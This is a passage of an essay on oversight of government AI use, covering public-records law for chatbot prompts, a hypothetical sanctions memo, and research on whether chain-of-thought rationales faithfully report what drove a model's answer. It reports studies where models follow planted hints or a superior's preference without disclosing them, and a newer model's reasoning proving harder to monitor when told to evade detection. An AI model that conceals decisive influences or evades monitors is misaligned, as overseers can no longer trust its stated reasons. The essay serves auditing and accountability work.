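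The requester could reply that the officer wrote the prompt and read the answer, whereas nobody at the funding agency in *Forsham* had reviewed the doctors' data. The requester could also point out that Congress has extended the definition of a record since that case. According to FOIA Wiki's *Records Subject to FOIA*, it now includes information that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". This would cover a company that the department hired to store its logs, but probably not a vendor that keeps prompts for 30 days to detect misuse.

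FOIA doesn't cover the National Security Council. A requester could ask the State Department for its copy of the port memo, but the Presidential Records Act governs a council staffer's prompt.

### Classification and deliberation

Even if the port conversation is an agency record, the department can withhold parts of it under an exemption. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information about defence or foreign policy. Because StateChat doesn't handle classified material, this exemption would matter mainly for consultations on the department's classified tools. A prompt containing secret cables would be as secret as the cables, and the answer probably would be too. A judge can read withheld documents in private to check an agency's claim, but judges usually defer to officials about what would damage national security.

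Exemption 5 is the larger obstacle for policy advice. Among other things, it includes the deliberative process privilege, which protects internal documents that came before a decision and formed part of the discussion about it. An agency generally still has to release facts that it can separate from the advice. It loses the privilege for a memo if it expressly adopts the memo's reasoning as the explanation for its decision, although a superior's approval alone isn't enough. Since 2016 it has also had to show that it can reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, and it can't claim the privilege for documents that are at least 25 years old.

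The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has already applied this exemption to records of AI use. Democracy Forward, an advocacy group that opposes many of the Trump administration's policies, asked how a team from the Department of Government Efficiency had used AI to choose housing regulations to change or eliminate. HUD withheld more than 100 documents and claimed that the exemption covered prompts and "deliberative AI input". Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, objects that HUD had no apparent precedent for this. She fears that agencies could hide how they made nearly any policy if they used AI in the process, and notes that they can choose to release deliberative material.

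The argument for the exemption is that advisers speak less frankly if they expect to read their advice in a newspaper. This doesn't apply to text generated by a model, because the model will generate the same text whether or not anyone publishes it.

A prompt can also reveal things the officer wrote candidly, such as that they distrusted an ambassador's report or didn't understand the sanctions statute. The answer may repeat those points, so releasing only the answer can reveal them too.

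These reasons justify blacking out parts of some conversations, but not everything a model generates. The department could often release the model's list of options and arguments without revealing what the officer thought of them. The case for secrecy also weakens after the policy has failed, because disclosure can no longer disrupt the decision. Some reason for secrecy remains, since other officers will notice what happened to this one.

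In January 2026, Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records treated certain ChatGPT conversations that employees hadn't shared as exempt working papers, according to the National Law Review. But it didn't let the governor's office withhold all the conversations that staff had shared or reviewed in an AI pilot. Under that approach, the port prompt might well stay secret, because the officer circulated the memo but not the conversation behind it.

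### The requests so far

Local governments have released the most revealing material. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), the media lawyer Steve Zansberg describes how reporters in Washington state obtained the ChatGPT conversations of staff in two cities. They found that half of a letter in which the mayor of Bellingham sought state money for a Native American tribe came word for word from the chatbot. Readers could not have learned this, or what instructions the chatbot was given, from the letter alone. The reporters also found prompts that allegedly showed bid-rigging. Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's conversations on the grounds that they were deliberative, as HUD had also argued.

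Zansberg wrote in September 2026 that no court had yet published a decision on whether the public can see officials' conversations with chatbots. According to a summary in Reason, he thinks existing principles strongly favour disclosure when the conversation concerns official work, but he expects poor record retention, high costs and claims of privilege to hinder it.

Democracy Forward has brought two federal cases that could produce a ruling on whether AI queries and outputs are agency records. Its *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used* announced the first, filed against HUD and the State Department in June 2025 after they failed to answer several requests. The State Department part of the suit concerns the alleged use of AI to monitor international students, not diplomatic advice. The National Law Review found no reported ruling on the agency-records question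 in that case.

The group filed the second suit on 1 October 2025 against HUD and three other agencies, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). One request sought the AI inputs and outputs connected with Schedule F, a plan to make many policy officials easier to dismiss. In the government's January 2026 answer to the suit, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (2026) admitted that it had acknowledged this request on 30 June 2025 and had sent nothing further before the lawsuit. The agencies listed eight defences, including that FOIA exemptions apply and that the requests may have been too burdensome or vague. None of the eight is specifically that prompts and outputs fall outside FOIA, although the agencies reserved the right to add more defences.

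The group has had some success outside court. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes a February 2025 guide that told agencies to use AI to check their policies against the administration's priorities. It also describes a HUD email about spreadsheets in which a "system" had marked parts of regulations for removal. These documents show how officials meant to use AI, but not the prompts or the model's outputs. The group sent requests to more than 15 agencies and is still waiting for a meaningful response to most of them.

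### A British minister's conversations

*New Scientist* used Britain's Freedom of Information Act to obtain a transcript of a minister's official use of ChatGPT. In January 2025 one of the magazine's journalists read an interview in which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he often had conversations with ChatGPT. Kyle's department refused a first request for his chat history because it included personal exchanges, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. The magazine then asked only for what he had written in an official capacity, and the department released it within a month.

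The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) is mostly mundane. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which had the most listeners. He also asked for simple explanations of antimatter, quantum physics and digital inclusion. The question closest to policy was why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, including cost, a shortage of skills and a lack of government support, and then suggested grants and training. It cited no sources. The transcript doesn't show whether Kyle checked the answer or acted on it.

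Outsiders could at least judge what they saw. *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025), a post on a programmer's blog, used one of the questions as an example of a poorly considered prompt. A reader who knew small businesses could also have assessed the ten reasons.

The department chose to release the text without an order from a court or tribunal, so other departments didn't have to follow, and New Scientist overstated the release by calling it a legal precedent. Requests elsewhere often failed. When the journalist asked for the department's internal messages about the story, officials rejected the request as vexatious. The release was still unusual, because ministers' search-engine histories had stayed private. According to The New European, they stayed private because a search produces no new information. A chatbot's answer is new text, so that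 distinction is easier to defend than it first appears.

Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have nothing similar to release. According to Tech.eu, the government said in reply to a request made in April 2026 that neither had used a chatbot for ministerial business since their appointment in September 2025. Both use AI privately. Narayan has reportedly used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information, and the government treats this use as personal. A spokesperson said that officials use various AI tools to support the work that ministers direct.

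#### Whether disclosure moves the conversation elsewhere

The evidence doesn't establish that the release of Kyle's history scared ministers away from chatbots, or drove them to use chatbots where a request wouldn't uncover it. Kendall and Narayan may have different habits from Kyle. Other ministers in the department hadn't used ChatGPT officially even before the release, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *ChatGPT history of ministers in DSIT* (2025). The 2026 reply is also consistent with ministers leaving the prompting to their staff, whose exchanges wouldn't be covered by a request for the minister's own history.

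The suspicion has a history, however, and Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, recalls early fears that the British law would drive officials to use sticky notes instead of formal records. Private messaging channels now threaten the law's benefits. Chatbots make evasion easier because the boundary between personal and official use is vague. A minister might read about export controls with ChatGPT on a Sunday and use an argument from the conversation in a meeting on Monday. The conversation would then affect official business, but the minister might sincerely call it personal.

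Researchers would need figures for official and personal chatbot use before and after a release to tell whether disclosure reduces use or shifts it to personal chatbots, and nobody is likely to have the figures for personal use. Governments can still give officials less reason to switch. They could provide a good approved tool, protect genuine brainstorming from disclosure, and require memos to state a model's role, whichever device it ran on. An official could break that rule only by making a false statement in a document that superiors will read.

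### The double black box

FOIA is least useful for classified advice, where a mistake may do the most harm. Ashley Deeks explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that classification hides national security decisions from the public, and that nobody can fully see how an AI system reached the recommendations behind them. An intelligence committee with every document in the port case would still not know why the model recommended sanctions, and a complete explanation of how the model works wouldn't help the public if they didn't know the government had consulted it.

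Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute, under which the president signs a written finding. Congress could at least require regular reports, as it does for offensive cyber operations. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff, who could build the technical knowledge that most members lack. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a March 2026 lecture in which she said procedural rules like these are easier to agree on than limits on what AI may do.

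Within the executive branch, Deeks would have government lawyers give early advice on whether to use a model for a given task and what data it should have. An interagency group would review the riskiest tools. She also looks to allies, who often see which systems the United States is building because they have to work alongside those systems. An allied government that distrusted a model could refuse to share intelligence or join an operation. She doesn't think any of these checks is sufficient, and she doubts that a treaty would work because governments could hardly enforce it.

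In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) accepts the diagnosis but questions whether the reporting laws would work for AI. A covert operation or a troop deployment is a distinct event that officials can report, but an AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results, so Congress would have to decide which ones it wants reported. Patel also asks whether members would need simulations to understand a system, and whether they could evaluate the material they received. She has little faith in technology companies, another check Deeks proposes, because they are campaigning for more AI in national security and less regulation.

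Her first objection is especially strong for policy advice. A duty to report each drone strike that used AI is workable, but a duty to report each chatbot consultation would give the committees more reports than they could read. It would be better to tie reporting to major decisions. When an agency reports a major sanctions or military decision to Congress, it could state whether a model had drafted the recommendation or the reasons for it. The committee could then ask for the log for that decision.

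Patel also wants the public to see more. Congress has required the government to consider declassifying important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and the published versions have shown people how some programmes work. She suggests treating inventories of national security AI similarly. A published inventory would show that the department had a classified chatbot, but not what the chatbot recommended about a port.

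### What cleared readers can demand

An inspector general has a statutory right to the department's records, and FOIA's exemptions don't limit it. FOIA also gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so the committees on foreign affairs could seek the port memo even if a journalist would receive a blacked-out page. If the case involved intelligence activities, the law would require agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", with some allowance for protecting sources and methods.

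The table assumes that each item still exists and that the readers have the necessary clearances.

| Item in the port case | Member of the public | Inspector general | Congressional committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final memo | Only the parts that no exemption covers | Yes | Can request or subpoena it, but the president may claim executive privilege |
| Prompt and answer in StateChat | The same, if they are agency records | Yes | The same as for the memo |
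| Copy held only by the vendor | Probably not | Can subpoena it | Can subpoena it |
| Interview with the officer | No | Yes, if the officer still works there | Can request or subpoena testimony |
| A new run of the prompt | No, because agencies needn't create records for a request | Can ask the department to arrange one | Can ask the department to arrange one |

The last two rows matter most when the log leaves the model's reasons unclear. A member of the public can only read the exchange, while an inspector general can ask the officer why the prompt mentioned the assistant secretary and ask technical staff to rerun the prompt without that line.

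These powers have practical limits. The heads of a few departments, including Defense, can block an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds if they explain why to Congress. A committee may have to negotiate for months, and the majority party may not want to embarrass its own president. Patel notes that privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need, and that the administration has been cutting oversight staff.

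Cleared readers also need to be told when AI was used. Deeks warns that Congress may not know that officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, and so have no reason to request the log. If the port memo included a sentence about the model's role, an inspector general would have a reason to request the log. Without that sentence, even the reader with the greatest legal access could study the memo and assume that the officer had written all of it.

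## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the advice

Suppose the inspector general has obtained the full log of the port consultation, including the chain of thought, the text the model wrote before its answer. The answer cites the ownership reports as the reason for sanctions, and the chain of thought works through the cables to the same conclusion. The prompt mentioned which way the assistant secretary leans, but neither the answer nor the chain of thought does. The inspector general can check whether the cables support the recommendation by reading them, but needs an experiment to find out whether they produced it.

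### What a faithful rationale has to do

A stated rationale is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the recommendation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four requirements, which would apply to the port memo as follows:

- Each step has to make a difference. If the model would still recommend sanctions after someone reversed the step about the share register, that step is irrelevant.
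- The conclusion has to depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else, such as the assistant secretary's preference.
- The rationale has to disclose every factor that was critical to the result, though not every calculation inside the model.
- The reasoning has to be sound by the standards of the field.

Barez and colleagues say soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but they then describe all four requirements as jointly necessary. An inquiry would do better to treat soundness separately, since a reader can judge it from the memo and the cables.

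Plausibility differs from faithfulness and depends on how convincing a reader finds the rationale. A well-argued memo can be plausible even if its stated reasons did not produce the advice. A faithful rationale can also be implausible, for example if the rationale is that the model chose sanctions because they came first in a list of options.

An unfaithful chain of thought can also help people detect misconduct. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a maths problem whose prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In METR's invented chain of thought, the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is false, but anyone reading the text can see that the model didn't get the answer by solving the problem.

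Another practical test of faithfulness is whether a reader can use the rationale to predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) give a model's output to a simulator, which must predict the model's answer to a changed question, such as one with evidence added or removed. Someone who had read only the port memo would predict that deleting the line about the assistant secretary would not change the recommendation. If the deletion does change it, the memo is misleading.

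### Planting a hint

The most common experiment gives a model a reason it might not disclose and checks whether it does:

1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
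4. A person or another model checks whether the rationale acknowledges the hint.

The method dates from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Those models are obsolete and lacked the training in extended reasoning that many current models receive.

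In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tested six kinds of hint on two models that did have such training. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so greater length did not indicate fuller disclosure.

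Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. He gave each model 498 questions from two academic benchmarks, once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used was only weakly related to its acknowledgment rate.

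The rates also depended on the hint and the method of judging. In his main method, Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. His second method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", then sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
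|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint is the closest to the port prompt, because both report the opinion of someone the model might defer to. The 43-point gap between the two methods probably arises because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often argued as if the professor's view had made no difference. In the port case, the model could similarly note in its chain of thought that the assistant secretary favours sanctions and then argue entirely from the cables. An investigator would need to decide in advance whether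 that counts as disclosure.

Differences in method also make it harder to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes his higher figure to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The ranking of models within his experiment is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

#### What reaches the final answer

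Officials often see only the model's answer, so disclosure in the chain of thought may not help them. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords separately in the thinking text and in the visible answer. In 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, he found them in these places:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
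|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. None of the 819 visible answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, contained a keyword, although 93% of its thinking texts did. For Qwen3.5-27B, keywords appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases. With the professor hint, keywords appeared in both texts in 58.8% of cases and in neither in 2.4%.

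Keyword counts are crude because words such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear by coincidence, and a search misses paraphrases. Young's definition doesn't require the model to have answered differently without the hint, so some models may have been wrong without it. But these problems are unlikely to explain why keywords appeared only in the thinking text more than 100 times as often as they appeared only in the answer. If the department saved the port answer without the chain of thought, it may have discarded the only text that mentioned the assistant secretary.

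#### Whether silence means unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale that leaves out a hint may simply be incomplete. Many influences enter a model's calculations, and any short text has to omit some of them. When they ran the hint experiment on three small models, at least 80% of the rationales counted as unfaithful. A substantial share of the same rationales passed other tests, including more than half for some models.

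They also generated 128 responses to each question instead of one. One model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in data tags or visual markers. They conclude that omissions of the professor hint are often a matter of selection, and that a missing mention alone doesn't prove unfaithfulness.

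The distinction is reasonable for someone studying how a model works, but it helps the assistant secretary very little, because they received only one memo. If that memo leaves out the influence of their own preference, it doesn't help them that another of 16 attempts would have mentioned it. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a rationale that omits a decisive factor for any reason fails the completeness requirement.

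A hint experiment can show that a model follows a certain kind of cue without disclosing it. A low disclosure score is evidence against relying on that model's rationales, but a high score doesn't show whether the model discloses influences that weren't tested. Because the researcher adds the hint, the experiment measures how the model tends to respond to similar questions, not what happened in a particular consultation.

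### Altering the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to damage it and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly by task.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed a stricter version. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps, changed one step (for example, a 2 to a 7 in a maths problem), deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the mistake and still reach the correct answer, point out the mistake and recover, or follow the mistake to a wrong answer.

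Jia and Mu's main model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, followed the mistake in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Without interference, its accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The maths problems had been altered differently from the others, so they ran further tests with matching alterations. Difficulty still accounted for nearly all the variation they could explain.

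The harder a task is for a model, then, the more its answer depends on the text it has written. This supports taking chains of thought more seriously on hard problems. However, Jia and Mu tested only small models, of seven to nine billion parameters, and one that was specially trained in reasoning followed far fewer of the mistakes in its text. A low score also doesn't always mean that the model ignored its text, because a model that points out an error and corrects it has processed the text. The judging model's instructions strongly affected how many cases it counted as corrections.

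A model may also behave oddly on altered text because it would never have written such a step. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by leaving the original chain unaltered. They cut the chain off after each step, let the model finish it 50 times from that point, and count how often the model reaches the same final answer. They treat a step as important if it durably changes that proportion by more than ten percentage points.

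In one geometry problem, two steps both began with "Alternatively" and proposed checking for an error. The first had no effect. The second found a sign error in a point's position and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Steps like the second made up only 1.8% of all steps in the main test set, and other models had great difficulty identifying them by reading. The best judge without special training achieved about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. Training on the task helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

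An inspector general reading the port transcript would face a similar problem. A sentence that looks decisive, such as "the ownership reports settle the matter", may come long after the model had effectively reached its recommendation.

Du and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a task that resembles policy advice more than maths does. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 accounts of personal disputes in which a community had strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. The model excused the author in 37% of cases without a cue, and in 95% when a cue suggested that the author was not in the wrong. With the cue, the share of responses containing any reasoning step that measurably influenced the verdict fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases, the cue had largely settled the verdict before the model wrote any reasoning.

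This method can also miss a logically necessary step, which scores zero if the model was bound to write something equivalent anyway. A zero therefore shows that the step didn't change the odds, but the model may still have needed it.

### Examining internal activity

Researchers can also study the numbers inside the model as it runs, rather than the text it writes. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others at Anthropic in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size, but when the researchers asked how it had done the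 sum, it described carrying the one.

Examining the model's internal activity comes closest to showing how it produced the advice, and can reveal a shortcut even when the written reasoning has no visible flaw. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a department renting a commercial model doesn't have. The detailed methods also take a lot of expert work for each example and can't yet explain a whole policy memo, while the less demanding ones mostly find correlations. Jia and Mu could often tell from Gemma's internal activity whether it was following an inserted mistake, but they mostly failed to change that behaviour by adjusting the same activity. The pattern they found therefore helped predict the behaviour but may not have caused it.

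### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it by other means. They base this partly on the experiments described above and partly on how models work. A language model processes many influences in parallel, but a text presents one line of argument, so even a good chain of thought describes only part of what happened. They add that models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so removing a written step may not change the answer.

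To find out how often researchers overlook this, they collected the 1,000 most recent papers on chains of thought up to June 2025 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify what each one claimed. They concluded that 217 of the papers relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning, so that their methods or safety arguments would fail if it wasn't. An earlier version of the paper, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), had put the figure at 244. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, which is too small a sample to conclude much from. The count measures how often researchers trust chains of thought, but it can't show whether that trust is misplaced in any given paper.

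METR replies that most safety work does not need the chain of thought to be faithful in every detail. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can do simple steps without writing them down, but it has to use the scratchpad for anything more complicated, and a reader can then see what it did there.

To test this, METR gave three models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. With some clues, the model could read off the answer without writing anything. With others, it had to do some work, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR collected 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without a chain of thought. It found only three in which the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for using it.

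METR also used another model to detect from the chains of thought, without the prompts, whether a clue had been involved. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had no clue. Those are good results, but the flags still need to be treated with care when the behaviour is rare. If 50 out of 1,000 chains of thought used a clue, the detector would flag nearly all of them, plus about 36 that did not use one.

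METR acknowledges some limits to the experiment. The models ignored many of the clues, so the researchers wrote an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues more often, which may also have made them mention the clues more. By a strict standard, which requires the models to acknowledge the clue in their text, they weren't reliable even on complex clues.

#### Where policy advice falls

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because under both, a chain of thought contributes to the answer on hard tasks and may contribute nothing on easy ones. Policy advice involves both kinds of task. A model probably has to write out some of its reasoning to do a good job of comparing 14 cables, noticing that the third contradicts the first two and working out how sanctions would affect a shipping company. The chain of thought is likely to show much of that work, so an investigator can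 use it to learn which cables the model compared and where it misread one.

Following a superior's preference takes no such effort. METR's clues included a professor's opinion, which was trivial for every model tested to follow. The line about the assistant secretary is just as easy to follow, and so are other influences relevant to an inquiry into policy advice, such as the order in which the officer listed the options or a standing instruction to support the administration's priorities. METR's reassuring result of three in 21,272 doesn't cover any of them.

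METR's detector did well even on trivial clues, but maths problems made its task easier. If a model can't solve a problem and uses a clue instead, the text has a gap where the solution should be. A sanctions memo would have no such gap, because the cables contain real arguments for sanctions and the model can present them whether or not they determined its advice. Policy questions also have no answer key, so researchers can't pick out cases that the model could only have got "right" by using the clue.

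Barez and colleagues have the stronger argument on the question that matters most to an inquiry, which is whether something other than the evidence changed the recommendation. But most of the research on this used multiple-choice questions and maths, and the experiment closest to policy advice used a very small model. A study of actual policy memos could change this judgement.

Chains of thought may be less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and overall Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The finding therefore gives no particular reason to think that a chain of thought about a port conceals anything. But METR's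 figures come from models released by mid-2025 and may not hold for Astra. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Auditing the port memo by changing one fact

The most useful test for an inquiry is a counterfactual one. The investigator runs the original prompt many times, changes one thing in it, runs the new prompt as many times, and compares the recommendations. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why the comparison is necessary. When a model adapts its answer to what the user believes, each response can be coherent by itself, and the problem appears only when someone compares responses to different users.

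Suppose the department has kept access to the model version that the officer used, and the inspector general's staff run the logged prompt 100 times. They then delete the line about the assistant secretary and run it another 100 times. Two analysts sort the 200 memos without knowing which prompt produced which. They agree beforehand that "consider sanctions if the ownership reports prove accurate" doesn't count as recommending sanctions. These are the invented results:

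| Prompt | Runs | Recommended sanctions | Of those, mentioned the assistant secretary's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the line | 100 | 82 | 6 |
| Without the line | 100 | 51 | Not applicable |

The difference is 31 percentage points. Since another 200 runs would give slightly different numbers, the staff also calculate a standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance:

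√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 100) ≈ 0.063

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result:

0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.063 ≈ 0.19 to 0.43

The line therefore made this model more likely to recommend sanctions, by about 19 to 43 points. With the same rates but only 20 runs of each prompt, the interval would be about 3 to 59 points, too wide for the staff to say much about the size of the effect.

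The 51 matters as much as the difference. Without the line, the model's answers split almost evenly, so the cables alone didn't settle the question. The assistant secretary would probably have wanted to know this, but could not have learned it from a single confident memo.

#### What the audit leaves unknown about the memo in the file

The audit shows how the model tends to respond to the prompt. Investigators also want to know whether the line changed one particular memo, but the results only put limits on how likely that is.

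Suppose each of the 100 runs with the line has a twin that omits the line but uses the same random draws. The model recommends sanctions in 82 of the runs with the line and in 51 of the twins. If the line never pushed the model away from sanctions, then 82 − 51 = 31 runs recommended them only because of the line. If it sometimes did, the number could be higher, but not above 49, because only 49 of the twins failed to recommend sanctions. So 31 to 49 of the 82 recommendations, or roughly 38% to 60%, occurred only because of the line, before allowing for chance variation in the runs.

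The memo in the file could belong to either group, so an investigator who named either the assistant secretary's preference or the ownership reports as the cause of the recommendation would be going beyond the evidence. Further runs would narrow the interval around the 31 points but wouldn't show which group the memo belongs to.

Only 6 of the 82 rationales mentioned the assistant secretary's view, yet the line about it changed the recommendation in at least 31 cases. At least 25 rationales therefore left out something that had changed the advice. The inspector general can fairly conclude that this model's stated reasons do not reliably show whether such a preference affected its advice, and that finding no mention of the preference in the filed memo is very weak evidence that it had no effect.

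If the department ran an open-weight model, staff could also test the filed memo itself using Du and colleagues' method, which is to cut the logged chain of thought at various points and have the model finish it repeatedly from each one. If nearly all the continuations recommended sanctions, even those that began after the first sentence, then the later discussion of the cables had done little to change the outcome, though staff still wouldn't know what had determined it. Commercial services often don't let customers restart a model partway through its reasoning.

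#### Further runs worth making

Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt and removes any mention of the assistant secretary, and either change might affect the answer. To rule out these effects, the staff could replace the line with a neutral one of the same length, such as a remark that the assistant secretary needs the memo by Friday. They could also change the line to say that the assistant secretary leans against sanctions. If the neutral version gives about 51 recommendations and the reversed version far fewer, the stated preference is almost certainly responsible.

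They should test the reasons the memo gave as well as the one it left out. If the model still recommends sanctions in about 80 of 100 runs after the staff remove the cables that report the navy's ownership, those cables can't have mattered much to the recommendation, even though the memo cited them. If the number drops to 20, they mattered a great deal. The cables and the preference may both matter, since the model might recommend sanctions reliably only when it has both.

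The staff should write down which changes they plan to test before running any of them. A long prompt contains dozens of details, and if the staff tested changes to 40 that had no effect on the advice, about two would still produce a 95% interval that excluded zero by chance. An investigator who wanted to blame or clear the assistant secretary could keep trying variations and report only the most convenient result.

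A large effect doesn't establish misconduct either, since the assistant secretary's preference may have been a legitimate reason for sanctions. The 31-point effect matters because the memo presented its recommendation as following from the cables alone, when it depended partly on that preference.

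## How a human adviser's stated reasons compare

In the hypothetical audit of the port memo, most of the model's rationales left out a preference that had changed its recommendation. A human adviser could have written an equally misleading memo. People sometimes hide their reasons, and psychologists have found that even people with nothing to hide often can't tell what influenced them. Some philosophers therefore object that critics of AI expect more openness from a machine than human advisers provide.

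### What people know about their own reasons

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one study, interviewers asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

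In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (in this case Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

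Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice infer its cause from general ideas about what usually affects such choices, rather than observing it directly. In one study, students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some got a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports about their own reactions were no more accurate than the other students' predictions.

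These studies show that something influenced a group, but not which members it affected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

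Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting later reports, they detected at most 26% of the switches. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as the ones they had. Some explanations cited a feature that only the wrong face had, which can't have been the reason for the choice. Others still gave the real reason and described the original face, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

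#### How well the findings have held up

Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch but were too embarrassed to mention it, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Members of the same team later switched samples of jam and tea, and tasters noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, tasters missed at least half.

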